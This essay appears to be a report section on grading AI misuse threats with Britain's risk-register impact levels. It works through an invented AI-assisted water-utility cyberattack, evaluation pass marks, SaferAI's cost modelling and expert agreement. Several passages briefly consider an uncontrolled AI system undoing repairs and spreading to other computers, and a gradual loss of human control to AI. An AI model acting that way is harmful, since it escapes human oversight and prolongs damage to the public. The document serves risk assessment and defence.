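### Thousands of small crimes

Fraud and extortion can do a lot of damage without producing a large event. These three campaigns are invented, and their levels come from the British bands.

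| Campaign | Attacks in a year | Harm per attack | Level of one attack | Yearly total | Level of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud against individuals | 400,000 | £5,000 | below 1 | £2 billion | 4 |
| Extortion of companies | 1,000 | £2 million | 1 | £2 billion | 4 |
| Disruption of hospitals | 150 | 2 deaths | 1 | 300 deaths | 4 |

No single attack in the table scores above level 1, but the attacks in each campaign together reach level 4 in a year. A register that lists separate emergencies would probably include none of these campaigns.

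California's definition of catastrophic risk could also miss these three campaigns, because it requires the harm to come from a single incident. The hospital campaign kills about six times as many people as the law's minimum, and the other two each cost about $2.6 billion, well over the financial threshold, but none of them would qualify if each attack counted as a separate incident.

There are good reasons for the single-incident wording. An investigator can examine whether a particular model contributed to one attack. Attributing a share of a year's fraud to that model requires estimating how much criminals would have stolen without it, and a company could dispute that estimate for years. Emergency planners also have their own reasons to consider events separately. If 150 hospital attacks are spread over a year, about three a week, neighbouring hospitals can usually take the patients, but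 if all 150 came on the same day, there would be nowhere to send them.

A total also depends on the period an analyst chooses. A fraud campaign that costs £2 billion a year is level 4 if the losses are counted over one year and level 5 if they are counted over five. An analyst who adds up small crimes therefore has to use a fixed period and state it beside the grade.

But ignoring the total would leave out some of the most plausible AI harms. According to the 2023 register, serious and organised crime costs Britain at least £37 billion a year, which would be level 5 if it came from one event. If AI raised that cost by 5%, the increase of £1.85 billion would be level 4 on its own, but the total would stay at level 5. For crimes that are already common, an analyst therefore learns more by grading the increase than the total.

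An analyst also needs a reason to add some crimes together and not others. For a developer, the natural test is whether the same safeguard would have prevented them. If thousands of unconnected fraudsters rely on one model to write their messages, the developer can reduce all of those frauds by changing the model. This test is sound for a company's own threat model but less suitable for a law, because the company would know much more than the regulator about which crimes belonged in the group.

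### Harm without an emergency

The 2020 edition of the British register included organised crime, along with other chronic risks such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are continuing problems that erode security, the economy or ways of life, whereas acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response. The government removed chronic risks from the classified assessment it completed in 2022, and so from the 2023 register, to make both more useful to people who respond to emergencies.

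Scoring a chronic risk as though it were acute shows why officials separated the two. The UK government estimates that antimicrobial resistance kills 7,600 people a year in Britain. Over the five-year period used for non-malicious risks, that is 38,000 deaths, and they are close to certain. The problem would score 5 for impact and 5 for likelihood, a corner of the matrix that is empty in 2026. Organised crime would join it there, and perhaps climate change. The worst part of the emergency planners' chart would then be full of problems that they can't solve with generators or field hospitals.

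But some problems are both acute and chronic, and the register grades only part of their harm. Its 2023 entry for poor air quality covers a 30-day episode of high pollution, although air pollution shortens lives all year round. The government accepts that current evidence can't separate the health effects of short episodes from those of long exposure. AI presents the same difficulty. In 2023 officials wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", and gave disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples.

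The UK government has since included the effect of AI's use and growing capability among the 26 chronic risks in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. Officials did not score these risks from 1 to 5, because they considered assessments based on probability and impact less effective for systemic, long-lasting problems. Instead, they reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another.

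Much of the AI entry is about misuse. Officials expect AI to make disinformation more convincing, to help with fraud and cyber attacks, and to let less skilled people attempt them, especially if they can get open-source models. They also warn that people might use advanced AI to design biological weapons. The entry also covers biased decisions, the use of personal data, energy consumption, and job losses that could reduce income tax revenue. Officials don't quantify any of these harms. The figure they highlight is for the computing power used to train AI models, which they say doubles every three to four months.

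The same document explains how organisations can use it, with an example that is close to a threat model. In the example, AI helps criminals design ransomware, attacks become more frequent and severe, and companies try to hire more security staff but can't find enough. Readers are then supposed to work out the consequences up to 20 years ahead and choose ways to reduce them. The exercise would help a company spot gaps in its defences, but two companies that completed it would have no way to compare the harm they had imagined, because it doesn't include estimates of deaths, costs or days of lost service.

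The AI entry doesn't mention the possibility of people losing control of an advanced system. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next National Risk Register would include such scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the responsible minister neither promised to include them nor ruled it out. He said that the government treats AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. His answer doesn't grade them, so it doesn't show how the government thinks they compare with a pandemic or a power failure.

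The new register came out five months later, and none of the additions the UK Government highlighted was for AI itself. The government still lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk, which the owners of acute risks have to take into account.

One addition lets officials score part of a slow harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the entry for interference in democratic processes includes deterioration of the online information space, along with attacks on election systems, intimidation, and leaks of stolen documents. Assessors can describe an emergency around an election because it has a date and a result, but they have no such event to assess if people gradually stop believing anything they read between elections.

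The government usually argues that it prepares for consequences whatever their cause, and this is its best defence for not giving AI its own entry. The new entry for digital resilience failure, which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, covers a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems. Plans for it would also help if an uncontrolled AI system were responsible. The argument is less convincing for recovery. Engineers dealing with a faulty software update can repair one system after another and expect the repairs to last, but an AI system that was still active might undo them or spread to other computers. The outage could then last much longer than planners had assumed.

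Asking risk owners to consider AI also works only where AI could make an acute risk worse. It suits cyber attacks, which have owners, scenarios and scores. Lost jobs and falling tax revenue have no obvious counterpart in the register, except perhaps public disorder. Willis and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility of "human disempowerment". People could gradually lose their influence over important decisions to AI systems without anyone dying, and perhaps without anyone ever declaring an emergency. In that case, adding more levels to the scale for deaths wouldn't help, because the score would be 0.

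The government's reason for not scoring chronic risks is persuasive for disempowerment or the loss of public trust, which have no agreed unit and no past cases to measure. It is much weaker for fraud and extortion, because officials already publish an estimate of what organised crime costs each year. They could put the yearly increase in that cost into the existing bands, as long as they labelled it as a rate and kept it off the matrix of emergencies.

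## How could a borrowed scale make an AI threat model testable?

An impact level becomes testable once someone specifies the amounts of harm it represents, because an evaluator can then work out what an attacker would have to do to cause that much harm. For example, the British register's overall grade for a cyber attack on water infrastructure is public, but a developer who wanted to turn that scenario into an AI threat model would have to supply most of the numbers.

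### Writing the severity statement

Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the scenario doesn't specify how many people lose water or for how many days, and it describes the attacker only as "a malicious actor".

A threat model needs a more specific attacker. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security considers financially motivated criminals the most likely cyber threat to water systems, but believes that state-sponsored groups also see these systems as a strategic target. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, sorts attackers into five tiers, from amateurs to the best-resourced state agencies, and assigns attacks on infrastructure to the fourth. The example here uses the third tier, because a developer would want to know if AI let a group at that level do what used to take a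 state. A third-tier group is roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million to spend.

The severity statement could then read:

> About ten experienced criminals use an AI model to disable the control systems of one British water company. About 200,000 people lose piped water for five days, and the company takes several months to rebuild its systems. Ten people die, another 150 fall ill or are injured, and the cost is £150 million. The overall impact is level 3, with a plausible range of 2 to 4.

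The range comes from a low and a high version of the same attack. Every number in the statement and this table is an assumption except the months of recovery and the level 3, which are public.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without piped water | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Days without it | 1 | 5 | 21 |
| Person-days without it | 50,000 | 1 million | 12.6 million |
| Deaths | 0 or 1 | 10 | 126 |
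| Casualties | 8 | 150 | 1,890 |
| Cost of the outage | £5 million | £100 million | £1.26 billion |
| Cost of rebuilding the systems | £20 million | £50 million | £100 million |

The deaths, casualties and outage costs all follow from three assumed rates: 10 deaths, 150 casualties and £100 million in losses per million person-days without water. Publishing the rates lets a critic check them. At these rates, for example, the loss of the Mythe treatment works in 2007 would have caused about 60 deaths and 890 casualties. If health records from that summer show far fewer, the rates are too high.

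Fixed rates are also a simplification, because the harm per day could rise as hospitals use up their reserves or fall once water tankers arrive. The high case combines the largest outage with the longest, so it is less likely than either alone.

### Scoring each kind of harm

The next step is to score the central case on the seven British dimensions. Only the overall 3 comes from the government.

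| Dimension | Score | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 3 | 1–4 | published bands, assumed casualties |
| Economic damage | 3 | 2–4 | published bands, assumed cost |
| Essential services | 3 | 2–4 | assumption |
| Environment | 2 | 1–3 | assumption |
| Behaviour | 2 | 1–3 | assumption |
| Security | 1 | 0–2 | assumption |
| International effects | 0 | 0–1 | assumption |
| **Overall** | **3** | **2–4** | published score, assumed range |

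The score for essential services is the most debatable, because the UK Government hasn't published bands for it. The government expects schools, hospitals and care homes to struggle without water, but says they may stay open if tankers or bottled water reach them. A score of 3 depends on enough of this help arriving for 200,000 people over five days. Someone who doubted that would choose a 4, which would raise the overall level.

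The overall level here is the highest of the seven scores. The team has to state that rule, because taking the mean would give 2 instead of 3. The match with the government's 3 isn't evidence that the assumptions are right, since many other combinations would also produce a 3.

### What an attacker must achieve at each level

At the assumed rates, an outage reaches level 3 at about half a million person-days and level 4 at about 2.7 million, where casualties pass 400. This table lists what an attacker would have to do to reach those amounts and how an evaluator could test for it. It includes two versions of level 4, each with 4.2 million person-days.

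| Level | Outage | What the attacker must achieve | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 people for 1 day | Stop one small, poorly defended system until staff can run it by hand | How often the attack works on a system of this kind |
| 3 | 200,000 people for 5 days | Disable a whole company's systems and keep supply down while staff try to restore it | Whether the attackers can finish a long task and keep their access for days, and how quickly engineers recover |
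| 4 (wide) | 600,000 people for 7 days | Do this to three companies at about the same time | How much extra human work each additional company requires |
| 4 (long) | 200,000 people for 21 days | Keep one company's supply down despite repeated repairs | How long recovery takes while the attackers are still active |

If a model broke into one small test system nine times out of ten, that would be strong evidence for a level 2 threat. It would be weak evidence for either version of level 4, because the test doesn't show whether the attackers could repeat their success on unfamiliar equipment or outlast a repair team. An evaluator who raised the stated level from 2 to 4 would therefore need a different test, not just a higher pass mark on the old one.

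Recent American incidents show why breadth and recovery need separate measurements. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) describes reports of cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven states that month, but the number of states doesn't show how many people lost water. In an attack described by the congressional watchdog GAO (2026), a water system had to stop pumping at one station temporarily and switch to manual operation. The attackers had disrupted the controls, but manual operation can keep much of the harm from reaching customers, so a test that ended when the attackers gained control would miss the effect of recovery.

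Murray and colleagues make a similar comparison between electricity companies of different sizes. In their smaller scenario, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. In the larger one, about a million customers lose power. Their estimates suggest that more capable AI would draw attackers towards the larger companies, but that successful attacks would increase more against the smaller ones. A test on small targets could therefore show a real increase in danger without showing that the worst attacks had become much easier.

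### Turning the level into a pass mark

The table still needs numerical thresholds for testing a model. A level 3 criterion might be that the criminals cut off a simulated company's supply for five days in at least 30% of exercises with the model and no more than 10% without it. The comparison shows how much the AI contributed.

The number of exercises also matters. If the attackers succeed in 3 of 10 exercises with the model and 1 of 10 without it, the result meets the criterion, but a difference at least that large would appear about 29% of the time even if the model had no effect. If they succeed in 12 of 40 with the model and 4 of 40 without it, the percentages are the same, but that chance falls to about 2%.

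Eighty exercises of five days each would be very expensive, so a team would probably test stages of the attack separately and multiply the chances of success. This works if each stage's chance is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. Murray and colleagues use this approach for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. Ten of their steps can fail, and their most likely success rates without AI run from 30% to 90%. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall chance of about 2%.

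The same arithmetic shows which stage to test first. If four stages each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack works 6.6% of the time. Perfecting one of the easy stages raises this only to 7.3%, but doubling the success rate of the hard one raises it to 13%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends building a risk model partly because it can reveal a bottleneck that attackers rarely get past without AI. For a level 4 attack, the bottleneck might be keeping the water off for three weeks, which a test of breaking into networks would not measure.

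### Why a test score isn't a severity level

Suppose a model helps attackers break into eight of ten test networks. If each network represents a water company with 5,000 customers that restores supply in a day, a successful attack causes 5,000 person-days without water. If each represents a company with 500,000 customers that needs ten days, the figure is 5 million. The score is 80% in both cases, but a successful attack does 1,000 times more harm in the second.

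To get from a score to a level, an analyst needs to know whom the target serves, how long recovery takes, and how each day of disruption affects people, none of which is a property of the AI model. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard rating for software flaws, has a similar limit. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), it rates a flaw mainly on the flaw's own characteristics and largely leaves out how likely attackers are to exploit it in a particular setting. The paper also notes that cyber attacks can spread across connected systems, so the harm may extend well beyond the network an evaluator tested.

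Murray and colleagues call capability tests an imperfect proxy for risk, and their study shows that connecting the two takes a lot of judgement. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws. They asked experts how an AI that could solve a task of a given difficulty would affect real attacks. The experts found this especially hard to judge for the last stage of a ransomware attack, when the criminals persuade the victim to pay. Some thought a strong AI would help with persuasion, while others doubted that skill at technical puzzles was any evidence of skill at negotiation.

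### A provisional grade and a refined one

A team can still publish a grade before it has all this information, as health officials do early in a pandemic, if it states which evidence would change the grade. For the water attack, a provisional entry might be "level 3, range 2 to 4, recovery time not yet tested". The team would then run a recovery exercise with water engineers and replace the assumed five days with a measured figure.

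In this table, the number of people stays at 200,000 and the cost of rebuilding stays at £50 million, while the score for essential services is assumed to change with the other scores.

| Days without water | Casualties | Total cost | Refined level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | £90 million | 2 |
| 5 | 150 | £150 million | 3 |
| 14 | 420 | £330 million | 4 |

The AI model is the same in all three rows. The grade depends on how quickly the company can restore its supply, which an AI developer can't discover by testing the model alone. Assuming a slow recovery would overstate the threat when the company is well prepared, and assuming a quick one would understate it when the company is badly prepared. If companies vary this much, the threat model should have a separate grade for each kind of company instead of an average.

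The refined grade also needs a date, because a new AI model might let the attackers interfere with repairs. The old recovery exercise would then no longer be a fair test.

### How SaferAI estimates harm

Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly loss in dollars from nine kinds of cyber attack, rather than assigning severity levels. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), their companion paper, explains that they started with cyber attacks because AI is already increasing the risk and the harm is relatively easy to quantify. They hope to extend the method to weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

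For ransomware, they divide the damage into the ransom and the cost of recovery. In their scenario for small and medium-sized firms, attackers seek about $100,000 on average, compared with about $1 million from a large company. The experts disagreed about whether AI would raise these amounts. Some pointed out that a ransom depends mostly on what the victim can afford, and that a larger demand might drive a small firm out of business. Others expected nastier attacks, such as threats to harm hospital patients, which could extract much more. On recovery, some thought AI would help attackers reach more valuable systems, but others replied that small firms have such weak internal defences that attackers can already reach nearly everything.

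Human experts estimated only this scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a statement of confidence for up to 50 combinations of risk factor and AI ability. They discussed their reasoning in a workshop, then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

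Replacing human experts with simulated ones matters most for estimates of quantities. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the harm.

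In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected loss. Greater damage per attack contributed to the increase in some of them. Anterola and colleagues assume in their main cyber calculation that AI leaves damage per attack unchanged, and this result is a reason to doubt that. The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, at least partly because the simulated experts gave much narrower ranges than the ones they started from. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures are also a year old, and today's leading models are probably closer to the hypothetical AI that Murray and colleagues describe, which can solve every task in both benchmarks.

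Measuring harm only in dollars would also have changed the grade of the water attack. At the assumed rates, the outage that affects 600,000 people for seven days costs £420 million plus rebuilding. That is level 3 unless rebuilding costs more than £580 million, but the outage also causes 630 casualties, which is level 4. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure can kill people, but chose a single unit for simplicity.

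An estimate of yearly loss also can't be converted directly into an impact level, because it doesn't show how large each attack is. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, and that probability would fit the British bands well. A team could report, for example, the chance that a successful attack reaches level 4. The current models don't provide this, because their ranges show uncertainty about the average yearly loss rather than variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have rare, extreme values that experts find hard to account for when estimating an average.

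If no criminals like those in the water example attempt such attacks today, the baseline is zero attempts a year, and an estimate that AI will double or triple the number is meaningless. Murray and colleagues recognise this problem with attacks that AI makes possible for new kinds of attacker. Someone has to estimate the number of attempts directly, with no past figure to start from.

### Would two groups give the same grade?

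The nine ransomware experts' estimates of quantities, including the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a loss has no upper limit. Even so, a severity grade depends on quantities like these, and a developer would most need one for the most capable models, where the experts disagreed most.

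The experts also differed in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking it into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

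These experts estimated amounts, so their results don't show how often they would have chosen the same level. Wide bands would hide differences between estimates within a level and exaggerate small differences between estimates on either side of a boundary.

Any team can measure its own agreement with a simple exercise. Two groups grade the same 20 scenarios without consulting each other, and the team counts how often they choose the same level. Suppose they agree on 12 scenarios, or 60%. If each group gives half its scenarios a 3, a quarter a 2 and a quarter a 4, they would agree on 37.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how much of the remaining gap they closed:

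(60% − 37.5%) ÷ (100% − 37.5%) = 0.36.

The groups therefore achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance. Correcting for chance matters even more if both groups give nearly every scenario a 3, because they would then agree most of the time without distinguishing the scenarios.

Running the exercise twice would help show why the groups disagree. In the first round, they would get only a description of each attack and have to estimate the harm. In the second, they would also get the number of people affected, days of disruption, deaths, casualties and cost. If agreement rises sharply in the second round, the groups mainly disagreed about what the attack would do. If it hardly changes, the likely cause is the scale itself, especially the dimensions without published bands.

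The groups shouldn't see an official grade before they choose their own. Murray and colleagues worry that experts who review a finished model adjust their estimates towards its numbers, and a group that knew the government had given the water attack a 3 might do the same. Agreement can also come from shared blind spots. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human ones did, possibly because their invented personalities were too similar. Two groups of AI evaluators from the same company might agree for a similar reason, so each group should include someone who has run a water system.

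A large disagreement about one scenario can be more useful than the overall count. One group might grade the water attack 2 because it expects engineers to restore the supply in two days, while the other grades it 4 because it expects them to need two weeks. The team could then ask a water company how long its engineers would take.
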